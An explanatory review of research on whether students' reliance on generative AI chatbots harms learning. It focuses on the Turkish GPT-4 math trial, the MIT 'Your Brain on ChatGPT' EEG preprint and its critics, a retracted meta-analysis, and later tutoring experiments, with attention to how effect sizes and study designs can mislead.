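# Student reliance on generative AI and harms to learning

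## Assisted performance, learning and how studies tell them apart

Generative AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, write text, solve problems and explain ideas on request. Students quickly began using them for homework, essays and exam preparation. In a nationally representative 2025 survey by the research institute RAND, 54 percent of American middle and high school students reported using AI for school, according to *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a Stanford University overview. The effect on their learning is disputed. Two studies have shaped much of the public debate: a field experiment with GPT-4 in a Turkish high school, and an MIT preprint (a paper posted before peer review) on essay writing with ChatGPT.

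Suppose a student completes an algebra worksheet by typing each problem into a chatbot and copying out the solution. She gets every problem right, but a week later she fails a test without the chatbot. A teacher who saw only the worksheet would think she had mastered the chapter. The worksheet measured her *assisted performance*, meaning how well she does on a task while the AI tool is available, whereas the test measured her *learning*, meaning what she can later do or recall without it.

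Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before chatbots existed. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) describe performance as what people visibly do during a task, often with outside support, and learning as a lasting change that they can carry to new situations on their own. In their first example, a student crams the night before a test, does well and soon forgets the material. A chatbot can create a much wider gap between performance and learning because it can supply the whole answer. They also cite an experiment in which undergraduates gave better feedback on classmates' work with an AI assistant, but the improvement shrank once the researchers removed the assistant.

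### Why effort matters, and where a chatbot fits

Practice works partly because it is hard. Trying to recall a fact usually strengthens memory of it more than rereading does, and students tend to remember answers they generate themselves better than answers they read. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke on the value of retrieval. In a 2006 experiment by Roediger and Karpicke, students read a passage, then either reread it or wrote down what they remembered. The rereaders recalled more after five minutes, but the students who had practiced recall were clearly ahead after a week.

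Learning scientists call such obstacles "desirable difficulties". *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review of research relevant to schools, notes that these difficulties improve long-term retention even though they lower immediate performance and feel less effective. Students who judge a study method by how smoothly it goes will therefore often give up these difficulties for a method that works less well.

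*Cognitive offloading* means handing mental work to an external aid, such as a list, a calculator or a chatbot. People do this all day, mostly without harm. Whether it harms learning depends on which work they hand over. A chemistry student loses no practice in chemistry when a chatbot formats her references, but she does when it balances her equations. Fesler and colleagues describe a German experiment in which college students researched a question with either a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbot users reported less mental effort and reasoned less well. Students can also offload judging their own work. Yan and colleagues cite an essay-writing experiment in which undergraduates had the AI check their drafts against the grading criteria instead of doing it themselves. The experimenters called this habit "metacognitive laziness".

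The same chatbot can act as a tutor. It can explain a step that the textbook skips, answer a follow-up question late at night, or show a student where her attempt went wrong. This help doesn't replace her effort, and it may keep some of that effort from being wasted. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) includes both uses in one economic model of a student writing an essay. In the model, tutoring makes each minute of reading and searching more productive, while having the AI write the essay removes the reason to work hard at either reading or writing. Theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger.

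### What a sound test needs

If students who use chatbots score lower on exams than students who don't, that is weak evidence that chatbots harm learning, because struggling students may be the most likely to ask for help. Studies can address this problem by randomly assigning which students get the tool, so that any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance.

Studies also need a comparison group, because a class that improves over a term with AI might have improved just as much without it. What that group does can make the result hard to interpret. Lawson and colleagues describe students who look things up in ChatGPT while their peers solve the same problems without help. A gap between the two groups could come from the AI or from having any help at all.

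Studies usually measure learning with an *unaided test*, taken without AI, notes or other help. Ideally, students take it some days after studying, because cramming and rereading both appear to work when the test comes soon after.

Researchers report effects in different units, and the choice of unit changes how large an effect sounds. Suppose a control group averages 40 out of 100 on an unaided test, with a standard deviation (SD) of 20, and a group that practiced with AI averages 36. The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average. The AI group's average is lower by 4 points, which is 10 percent of the control group's average (4/40) or 0.2 SD (4/20). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the AI group is at about the 42nd percentile of the control group, where the 50th would mean no effect.

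Each unit can mislead in its own way. On an easier test with a control average of 80, the same 4 points would be only 5 percent. If the scores were closer together, with an SD of 10, the 4 points would be 0.4 SD. Researchers like SDs because they can use them to compare results from tests with different scales, but a reader also needs the control group's average and spread to see what happened to the students.

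Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment that meets all these requirements. They recruited 211 undergraduates and gave each an unfamiliar topic: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. Sessions ran in two computer labs at a time, with AI allowed in one lab chosen at random. Students had up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write an essay of about 500 words, then answered five multiple-choice questions without aid. A week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again unaided.

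The students with AI access learned more. On the first test they scored 7.2 points above the control average of 56.3, a gain of about 13 percent or 0.28 SD. A week later they scored 3.9 points above the control average of 50.0, or 0.21 SD. The lead nearly halved in points but shrank by only a quarter in SDs because scores on the second test were less spread out. These gains are modest. With five questions worth 20 points each, the first gain equals about a third of a question per student. Still, they are evidence against the claim that access to a chatbot always harms learning.

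These results do not show that students at home will gain. Both groups spent about the same time on the task, so the experiment did not test what happens when a student uses AI to finish in half the time and then stops. How the students used the tool may also matter. Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to classify 61 percent of the AI users as working with the AI, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9 percent as having it do the work. The second group handed in better essays in the first session but had no advantage a week later, when they wrote unaided. That fits the algebra student's story, but it is weak evidence because students chose how to use the tool and the second group had fewer than ten people.

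### A small evidence base and some misleading averages

Few experiments are this careful. Fesler and colleagues searched a Stanford repository of 818 papers, current to October 2025, and found 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. The share is low partly because nearly half the papers were technical work, such as testing software, and about as many were descriptive. Of the 20, 14 dealt with students' use of AI, and none of those took place in an American school. AI generally improved students' work while they had access to it, but the results were mixed after they lost access.

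In a November 2026 update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues raised the count to 52 studies, 42 of them on students. Among 868 newly added papers, they found 201 experiments or near-experiments, 32 of which met their standard. They conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use has a consistent effect. In the new studies that found lasting gains, the follow-up tests came three days to a week later, so how students do after months is still unknown.

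Other researchers have sought a firmer answer through meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into one average. The best known of these meta-analyses was later retracted. In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published "The effect of ChatGPT on students' learning performance, learning perception, and higher-order thinking". They pooled 51 studies and reported large benefits, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. These included a gain of 0.867 SD in learning performance, which would be 17 points on the invented test above. The paper drew about 400,000 views, according to Riley (2026) in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*.

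A preprint titled *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* listed errors in the data taken from the original studies, inconsistent reporting and faults in the analysis, and urged the editors to consider retraction. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's meta-analysis on April 22, 2026. The retraction notice, as quoted by the NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, cites "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in the conclusions.

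Retracting Wang and Fan's meta-analysis removed one bad average but did not fix a deeper problem with the underlying studies, some of which did not test what students could do without ChatGPT. Lawson and colleagues examined studies from that paper and from a similar meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which had reported a gain of 0.70 SD. The ChatGPT group used ChatGPT during the final test in 8 of the 46 comparisons examined from Wang and Fan's paper and 7 of the 63 from Deng and colleagues' paper. In one of these, students translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated it by hand. About another fifth of the comparisons in each set had no direct measure of learning and often relied on students' self-ratings.

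Even direct measures of learning are hard to interpret. In the Deng set, 27 comparisons with a real test of learning favored ChatGPT. Only one clearly gave both groups equivalent teaching methods, practice and study time. Eleven clearly did not, and the other 15 reported too little detail to tell.

Meta-analyses are also subject to *publication bias*, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often than studies that find nothing. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a preprint that covers 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses, estimates an average effect of 0.196 SD after correcting for this bias, about a third of the uncorrected figure. Its predicted range for individual studies is −1.5 to 1.9 SD, which includes both severe harm and enormous benefit.

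New meta-analyses still report gains. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the retracted paper's, pooled 132 results from 36 studies of university students and found an average benefit of 0.499 SD. Of those results, 88 are students' ratings of themselves and only 20 come from standardized tests. The test results averaged slightly higher, at 0.551 SD, so the self-ratings do not account for the benefit. But Fan and colleagues did not examine whether the benefit depended on students having AI during the test, so their analysis cannot show how much of the 0.499 is learning.

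In programming courses, the measured effect of AI on exam results depends heavily on whether students can use it in the exam. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies, with 1,069 participants, that compared exam results after lessons with and without AI. The overall gain was small, at 0.14 SD, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gain was 0.76 SD in studies that allowed AI in the exam, while the effect was practically zero (−0.06 SD) in studies that did not.

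The pooled effect of 0.14 SD describes neither exams with AI nor exams without it. It mostly reflects the mix of studies, so adding a few more in which students keep the chatbot during the exam would raise the average even if no one had learned more. Splitting the studies by exam type has weaknesses too, because only three studies allowed AI in the exam and six of the ten did not assign students at random. The effect of −0.06 SD in exams without AI does not prove that AI is harmless to learning. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.36 to 0.24 SD, so there could have been a real loss or a real gain in these courses.

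## The Turkish high school experiment with GPT-4

The best-known experiment on how students perform without a chatbot they have practiced with took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) reported that students who practiced math with a ChatGPT-like tool scored higher than their peers during practice but lower on an exam taken without it. Their 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the detailed scores behind the percentages in the published abstract.

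Nearly 1,000 students took part, in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's math curriculum. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied, such as combinatorics, and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam, in which each problem closely matched one from the practice. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades, so students had a reason to take the exam seriously, but also to get the practice answers right by any means available.

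The groups differed only in the practice period. Control classes had their textbooks and notes, and no devices. The other classes also got laptops with one of two chat tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4. *GPT Base* resembled ordinary ChatGPT, while *GPT Tutor* had *guardrails*, meaning instructions to give hints and withhold full answers. The researchers assigned whole classes to a tool, and each class kept it for all four sessions. The school places students in its ordinary classes at random, so chance determined which tool each student got. The main analysis covers 839 students. It excludes honors classes, which the school fills differently, and students who skipped a background survey. Graders from outside the school marked the students' papers.

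### Two prompts for the same problem

GPT Base and GPT Tutor looked identical on screen. They differed in the hidden prompt, the instructions that GPT-4 received along with each problem. In one 11th-grade problem, students had to find the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0.

The GPT Base prompt for this problem is only a few lines long. The researchers stated the problem, told GPT-4 to tutor the student, and asked it to follow the student's instructions carefully. A student who typed "what is the answer?" would usually get a full solution.

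The GPT Tutor prompt fills most of a page. GPT-4 had to ask students for their work so far before helping, start with the smallest possible hint, and never give the whole solution. It also had to tell students whether an answer they proposed was correct. For a problem about finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to a given line, the school's teachers supplied the solution: the given line has slope 2/3, a parallel line has the same slope, so y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), which simplifies to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. They also listed likely mistakes, such as taking the slope to be 2, the coefficient of x. GPT-4 had to warn students who did this that the equation was not yet in slope-intercept form.

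### Scores with and without the tools

The researchers put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences below adjust for each student's grades from the previous year, grade level, teacher, session and grader.

| | Practice, with the tool | Exam, unaided | 95% interval for the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group average | 0.284 | 0.321 | |
| GPT Base, difference from control | +0.137 (+48%) | −0.054 (−17%) | −0.097 to −0.011 |
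| GPT Tutor, difference from control | +0.361 (+127%) | −0.004 (−1%) | −0.029 to +0.021 |

Students performed much better with either tool while they could use it. On the exam, students who had practiced with GPT Base scored 0.054 below the control group. The control group's standard deviation was 0.277, so the loss was about 0.2 standard deviations. The same loss is 17 percent of the control group's average, which sounds larger partly because that average was so low.

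A 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance. For GPT Base it is 0.022, so the data are consistent with a loss of 3 to 30 percent of the control average. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the loss, but the size of the loss is quite uncertain.

The 17 percent figure also depends on the choice of analysis. Before the trial, Bastani and colleagues registered a plan to compare the groups' plain averages. That comparison gives a smaller loss of 0.035, or about 11 percent. Analyses that added more background variables or brought back the excluded students gave losses between 0.041 and 0.069. All of these analyses showed that GPT Base lowered exam scores, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

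GPT Tutor's estimated effect on exam scores is close to zero, with a standard error of 0.013, but this does not show that it did no harm. The confidence interval excludes a loss as large as the one estimated for GPT Base, but includes losses of up to about 9 percent and gains of up to about 7 percent. In a simple comparison of average exam scores, GPT Tutor students scored 0.028 higher than GPT Base students, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.052. There is therefore decent evidence that GPT Tutor was better than GPT Base, but no evidence that students learned more with it than with a textbook.

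Students misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. In a short survey after each exam, the GPT Base group rated their learning and performance no lower than the control group did. The GPT Tutor group rated their exam performance higher than the control group did, though the two groups' scores were about the same. In return for AI help, the GPT Base group was willing to give up about two minutes more of exam time than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group nearly four minutes more.

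During practice, GPT Base helped students with lower previous grades the most, and scores within classes moved closer together. The researchers detected no such narrowing on the exam.

### The crutch explanation

GPT Base might have lowered exam scores by teaching students wrong methods or by letting them finish the practice without thinking about it. Bastani and colleagues favor the second explanation and write that students used the tool as a "crutch".

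To see how often GPT Base was wrong, the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51 percent of the time. Its reasoning was wrong in 42 percent of replies, and in another 8 percent it used a sound method but made arithmetic errors.

These errors lowered students' practice scores. On problems that GPT Base always got right, it raised scores by an estimated 0.362, about as much as GPT Tutor did. On problems where its reasoning was always wrong, the estimated effect was 0.448 lower, which would leave students below the control group. Arithmetic errors lowered scores about as much as logical ones. High school students can usually spot an arithmetic error if they follow the working, so this suggests that many copied the answer without reading how GPT-4 reached it.

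Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem, so the researchers could also check whether students had learned faulty methods from GPT Base. If so, students should have done especially badly on exam problems when GPT Base had got the matching practice problem wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for GPT Base's logical errors.

The chat logs are consistent with this account. In the opening session, 38 percent of students' first messages to GPT Base repeated the text of the question, 29 percent asked for the answer, and only 8 percent asked for help solving it. The pattern was much the same in the fourth session. By then, the most common first message to GPT Tutor was an attempt at an answer.

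Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that students treat standard AI tools like "an answer machine" (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers randomly assigned the tools, not how students used them, so the trial does not show what would have happened if the same students had used GPT Base without copying.

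The test for misleading answers is also imprecise. The estimated carryover of logical errors to the exam is −0.029, with a standard error of 0.040. At GPT Base's average rate of logical errors, the interval allows them to explain anywhere from none to most of the exam loss. Arithmetic errors had a borderline negative association with exam scores. Taken at face value and applied to the average error rates, these estimates imply that the two kinds of error together account for a little over a third of the loss. Copying may well explain the larger part of the loss, but the trial does not rule out that wrong answers contributed.

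The message counts also need careful interpretation, because the researchers classed a whole conversation as superficial if a student asked for the answer or repeated the question even once. A student who pasted in a problem may have wanted the answer, or may not have known that GPT-4 already had the problem.

Distraction from laptops, which the control group didn't have, looks like a weak alternative explanation for the GPT Base students' loss, because GPT Tutor students practiced on the same laptops and showed no comparable loss.

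### Limits of the trial

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld full answers and had the teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes. The trial therefore cannot show which of these two differences protected students' exam scores. Correct solutions probably explain much of GPT Tutor's advantage during practice sessions, since that advantage disappears on problems that GPT Base always got right, but there is no similar evidence for the exam. Separating the two effects would take at least one more group, such as students whose chatbot had the correct solutions and gave them out freely.

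It is also unclear why GPT Tutor produced no gain. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that students may have lost interest once they realized it would not give them the answers. This explanation doesn't fit the chat logs very well, because students sent GPT Tutor more messages per problem than GPT Base, and the number grew with experience. Another possibility is that students used GPT Tutor to check guesses, as its prompt allowed, which would raise practice scores without teaching them much. Sungu said in the interview with Dolan that the team tested one tool with fairly simple prompts, and that the result should not count against better-designed tutors.

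Students took the exam at the end of the same session as the practice, too soon to measure lasting learning. A later exam might have shown a larger loss from GPT Base, or a smaller one if students had caught up through ordinary homework and revision. The experiment also covered only four sessions, so it could not measure the effects of relying on a chatbot all year.

The experiment covered one subject at one school, at a time when chatbots were new to most students. In the main sample, 77 percent of students had two college-educated parents and 62 percent had a private tutor, so many could get help elsewhere. Current chatbots are also far more reliable at school math than GPT-4 was in 2023, which should mean fewer misleading answers. But that reliability also makes copying more rewarding, since students who copy will now nearly always hand in correct work.

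### Later experiments

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, in three online experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the largest, people solved fraction problems either alone or with an assistant that already had the answers. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 71 percent of them and the control group 77 percent, a gap of 0.20 SD. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 percent.

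The evidence that AI made people give up more easily is less consistent. In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped 8 percent of the final questions, compared with 1 percent in the control group. In the large fractions experiment, the AI group skipped 10 percent and the control group 7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier fractions experiment found larger gaps in both solving and skipping, but it excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems. Weak solvers in the AI group could reach three by copying from the AI, so more of them remained in that group. All three experiments tested participants immediately, and those in the fractions experiments knew that wrong answers carried no penalty.

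Liu and colleagues also asked the AI users in the large fractions experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61 percent who mainly wanted direct answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who wanted hints or clarification solved 76 percent. This fits the crutch explanation, but people chose how to use the tool. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89 percent, well above the control group, which suggests that the groups differed in more than their use of AI.

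In March 2026, Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, to use NUMI, a math practice platform, with or without its guardrailed AI tutor. Sungu also worked on this trial. Both groups had videos, practice problems and immediate feedback, and students without the tutor saw a worked solution after each mistake. This is a harder test for the tutor than a comparison with textbooks alone, and it comes closer to isolating what the AI adds. Half the students also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so that copying one answer would not be enough.

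A week later, the students took a four-question test without help. Among those who had practiced under the three-in-a-row rule, 40.2 percent of the AI group and 37.0 percent of those without AI correctly answered the question on the first exercise they had practiced. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). The two groups did about equally well on the matching question from a topic they had not practiced, as one would expect if the tutor had helped with the practiced material. Among students without the rule, AI made almost no difference to the test results.

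The tutor changed how students practiced. Under the rule, AI users who made a mistake were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next attempt right, but they took almost three minutes longer to reach a correct answer and so got through fewer questions. A small gain from a single class period is encouraging, though it was measured with one test question per student.

Other trials have found clearer gains. Contractor and Reyes found a gain of 0.28 SD on the first test in their undergraduate experiment, but AI users were more likely to break the rules on that test. Excluding the rule-breakers reduces the gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on how the researchers identified them. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found that college students at Harvard learned more in less time with a custom AI tutor than in an active-learning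 class. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a gain of 0.15 SD on an unaided programming exam among 770 high school students in Taipei, but both groups had the same AI tutor, and the gain came from an algorithm that chose each student's next practice problem.

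## The MIT study of essay writing with ChatGPT

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a 206-page preprint from the MIT Media Lab, also shaped the public debate. Unlike the Turkish trial, which graded students' exams, this study mainly recorded electrical activity in people's brains while they wrote. The researchers reported weaker "connectivity" in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT than in people who wrote without help. They reported that some of the difference remained when ChatGPT users later wrote on their own, and they called the suspected long-term harm *cognitive debt*.

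The 54 participants were adults from five universities in the Boston area, most of them students. The researchers randomly assigned 18 to write with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tool, and everyone stayed in the same group for three sessions. In each session, participants picked one of three essay questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, and had 20 minutes to answer it. The questions were general, such as whether fortunate people have a duty to help others. After each session, the researchers interviewed the participants about what they had written.

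Eighteen people came back for an optional fourth session, where they returned to topics they had already written about. Nine had been using ChatGPT and now wrote without it, while the other nine had been writing unaided and now got ChatGPT. The four sessions took place over four months.

### What the electrodes recorded

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to detect small voltage changes that occur when many brain cells are active together. It tracks timing very well but shows only roughly where in the brain a signal comes from. Researchers usually split the signal into frequency bands, from slow waves (delta and theta) to faster ones (alpha and beta).

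Researchers calculate *connectivity* from these recordings. If the signal at an electrode over the forehead tends to predict the signal at one near the back of the head a moment later, the method gives a high value to the connection from front to back. This value describes a statistical relationship between the two signals. It doesn't show whether a nerve pathway has grown or withered, or what the person is thinking.

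Kosmyna and colleagues found that brain connectivity was strongest and most widespread in the unaided group, intermediate in the search engine group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. In the alpha band, 79 connections were significantly stronger in the unaided group than in the ChatGPT group, and 42 were significantly weaker.

Those two numbers count the electrode pairs on which each group had stronger connectivity, though they are easily misread as a 47 percent drop in brain connectivity. In their critique, *Commentary on Kosmyna*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), researchers in Vienna and Dresden, point out that such counts do not show how strong the connections were in either group. They add that the pattern is less consistent than the preprint's summary suggests. By the same count, the ChatGPT group was ahead of the unaided group in the beta band, and in some bands it had stronger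 connectivity than the search engine group.

### Quoting, ownership and essay scores

In interviews after the first session, the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. In the ChatGPT group, 15 of 18 people (83 percent) could not, compared with 2 of 18 (11 percent) in each of the other groups. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with groups this small.

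By the third session, 6 of the 18 ChatGPT users still failed to quote their essay correctly, while nearly everyone in the other groups succeeded. The gap between the groups therefore shrank over the months in which a debt was supposedly building up. After the first interview, participants knew they would be asked to quote their essays, so some may have paid more attention to their sentences. If so, the ChatGPT users had not lost the ability to remember what they wrote.

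The quoting test is also a debatable measure of learning. People who paste in a chatbot's paragraph haven't composed its sentences, so it isn't surprising that they can't recite them. Stanković and colleagues doubt that reciting one sentence shows learning, and would rather know whether participants understood their essay's argument. The interviewers asked about this, but the preprint does not report the answers. The critics also note that the search engine group quoted as well as the unaided group. If handing work to any outside tool builds up a cognitive debt, the search engine group should have shown some of it.

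The groups also differed in how much ownership they felt over their essays. In the first session, 16 of the 18 people who wrote unaided said the essay was fully their own. Half of the ChatGPT group said the same, and three people in that group claimed no ownership at all. In the search engine group, only six people claimed full ownership, but nobody claimed none, and many put their share at 70 or 90 percent. These answers may simply be accurate. Someone who let ChatGPT write half of an essay can say so without having lost a sense of control over her own thinking.

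Two English teachers and a purpose-built AI judge scored the essays. The teachers described some as nearly perfect in language and structure but "soulless". Essays within each group resembled one another in their wording and in the people and places they mentioned. According to the study's website, the ChatGPT group did worse than the unaided group on neural, linguistic and scoring measures. Stanković and colleagues think a more systematic comparison of the teachers' and the AI judge's scores is needed to tell whether ChatGPT improved the writing, made it worse or only changed it. In any case, scores for essays written with ChatGPT measure how well participants wrote with its help.

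### The fourth session and cognitive debt

The claim of lasting harm is based on the nine people who stopped using ChatGPT in the fourth session. Kosmyna and colleagues report that these people had weaker alpha and beta connectivity than the unaided group had reached with practice, which they interpret as under-engagement. Kosmyna made a stronger claim to TIME about how these participants had produced their earlier essays: "you basically didn't integrate any of it into your memory networks."

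The word "debt" comes from software engineering. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces it to the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping immature code to borrowing, because the time saved has to be repaid later. Kosmyna and colleagues apply the idea to thinking. They argue that people who repeatedly let a chatbot do the hard part save effort at first but later think less critically and creatively. Some software researchers now use the term for a team's fading shared understanding of its own code, which is a different problem from a change in a person's brain.

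The comparison behind the claim is uneven because the people who gave up ChatGPT were writing unaided for the first time in the study, whereas the unaided group had already done so three times. Practice alone could explain why the unaided group showed stronger connectivity by its third essay. A fairer comparison is with that group's first session, when it was also new to the task. In the preprint's summary table, the former ChatGPT users' connectivity falls between the unaided group's first and third sessions, which is roughly what one would expect if three sessions with ChatGPT had done them no harm and perhaps some good.

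That comparison is also confounded, because the former ChatGPT users were writing on a familiar topic and the beginners were not. Stanković and colleagues warn that seeing the same question twice may change brain activity and behavior. They suggest adding groups that return to a familiar question with the same tool as before. To test for cognitive debt directly, the researchers could also have had the former ChatGPT users write three unaided essays. If their connectivity had caught up by the third essay, there would be little reason to think ChatGPT had a lasting effect.

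When the people who switched in the other direction used ChatGPT for the first time, their connectivity went up, in all frequency bands according to TIME. Kosmyna and colleagues treat this as a good sign, and it may be one, because people who have already worked out their own view of a topic may use a chatbot more actively. But the rise could also come from the novelty of the tool, or from the work of comparing its suggestions with an essay they had already written. With nine people and no group that stayed with its original tool, the data can't separate these explanations.

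The fourth session's evidence on memory is contradictory. According to the abstract, people who moved from no tool to ChatGPT had better recall. Stanković and colleagues found that the results section reports more accurate quoting among those who moved from ChatGPT to no tool, while the discussion reports the reverse. Until someone resolves this, the session can't count as evidence about memory.

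### How many people, and how many tests

Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the more usual 80 percent chance, the same formula gives about 100. With the study's 54 participants, the chance is only about one in two. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only the larger estimates reach statistical significance. The small sample is a serious problem for the brain data and for any result based on nine people, but it matters little for the quoting gap in the first session, which was very large. Some comparisons of individual essay topics used only two to four essays per group.

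The number of statistical tests is a separate problem. The headset had 32 electrodes, which makes 992 directed pairs (32 × 31), and the researchers ran up to 1,000 analyses of variance, a standard test for differences between groups. If the groups did not differ, about 50 of 1,000 tests would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for this "when multiple comparisons were involved", but Stanković and colleagues object that this leaves unclear which tests were corrected and how strictly. The preprint also doesn't report the results of the analyses of variance, only the follow-up comparisons between particular groups or sessions.

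The critics also list smaller faults. One figure refers to a group that switched from no tool to a search engine, though the study describes no such group. The discussion describes the unaided writers as more satisfied with their essays, but they were the least satisfied group in the first session and were never as satisfied as the search engine group. These criticisms mean that readers can't check the main brain finding from what the preprint reports, but they don't show that the finding is wrong.

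### Why weaker connectivity is not less learning

Even if people who write with ChatGPT do show weaker brain connectivity while they write, some difference on an EEG would be expected, because writing an essay unaided and prompting a chatbot are different activities. People who type their own sentences for 20 minutes also move their hands and eyes differently from people who read and paste.

The differences in brain connectivity do not by themselves show that the ChatGPT users learned less. Stanković and colleagues note that such differences can reflect shifts of attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation. Less activity can even go with greater skill, since practiced people sometimes do a task with less effort. On the study's website, the team acknowledges that it did not analyze the strength of the brain waves, which might have shown whether some participants were working more efficiently.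 The team also says that EEG cannot precisely locate signals from deep structures such as the hippocampus, which is central to forming memories. That makes Kosmyna's remark about "memory networks" hard to support from these recordings.

The study did not test whether participants knew more about a subject afterwards, or whether three sessions with ChatGPT had made them worse at writing than they were at the start. Participants did offload cognitive work, at least those who had ChatGPT write most of the essay. It's reasonable to worry about students who do this every week, but the EEG recordings don't strengthen the case for that worry.

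### What the researchers say about their study

The website calls the study preliminary and lists its limitations. The study had few participants, drawn from neighboring institutions, and used a single chatbot, and its results may not apply to tasks other than essays. The team did not separate stages such as finding ideas and drafting, so it can't say where in the process the groups diverged. Participants also complained of time pressure, and Stanković and colleagues observe that this may have led them to rely on their tools more than they would at home.

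Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, ask journalists not to write that chatbots make people "dumb" and to avoid words such as "harm", "damage" and "brain rot", because the paper did not use them. The request is fair given the data, but the preprint's abstract warns of a "likely decrease in learning skills", which most people would call a harm. PsyPost and others repeated that phrase. The corresponding sentence on the website mentions only exploring "any potential changes in learning skills", which is closer to what the study can support.

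The study does not seem to have been published in a journal. *PAUSE* (September 2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, still calls it a preprint. China's national preprint platform dates its record of the study December 31, 2025, which may indicate a revised version, though the date doesn't show what changed. In August 2026, the FAQ still described peer review as at its very beginning and included no reply to the critique by Stanković and colleagues.

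### Two experiments that did test learning

Contractor and Reyes also had undergraduates write a timed essay with or without AI, and found that AI access raised scores on unaided tests. A week later, the students wrote a second essay without any resources. Graders rated the essays of students who had previously had AI access 0.24 standard deviations above the control group's.

That second essay resembles the MIT study's fourth session. In both, people who had written with AI wrote without it and were compared with people who had already practiced writing unaided. This put the AI group at a disadvantage, but in Contractor and Reyes's experiment it still did better. One session with AI is much less than three, so this doesn't rule out a debt that builds up slowly, but it does show that using a chatbot doesn't automatically lead to weaker writing. The essays that students wrote with AI access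 were also no more alike than the control group's, whereas the MIT team's AI users wrote similar essays.

The gain probably came from how students spent their time. Those with AI access spent 5.3 percentage points less of their time writing and 4.4 points more reading and searching. They asked the chatbot to explain concepts more often than to draft text. They also enjoyed the task more. About 30 percent of the students allowed to use AI did not use it, and the reported gains are averages over the whole group. If access made no difference to the non-users, the immediate gain among users would be about 10 points out of 100 instead of 7.

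The gains faded for the few students who had the AI write for them, as the idea of cognitive debt would predict. But those students chose to use it that way, and they may already have been less interested in the topic.

In a trial in Brazil, Barcaui (*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, 2025) randomly assigned 120 business undergraduates to study topics in artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or by traditional means. The students worked on their own, with little guidance on how to use the chatbot. On a surprise test about 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5 percent of the answers right and the traditional group 68.5 percent, a difference of 0.68 SD. This loss is more than three times the one Bastani and colleagues found with GPT Base.

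The true effect could be much smaller. Barcaui's reported statistics imply that only about 85 of the 120 students took the final test, and that the 95 percent interval for the loss runs from about 4 to 18 percentage points. If weaker students were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the comparison is no longer purely randomized. The scores also come from a single test after 45 days, so they can't show whether the ChatGPT users had learned less or forgot faster.

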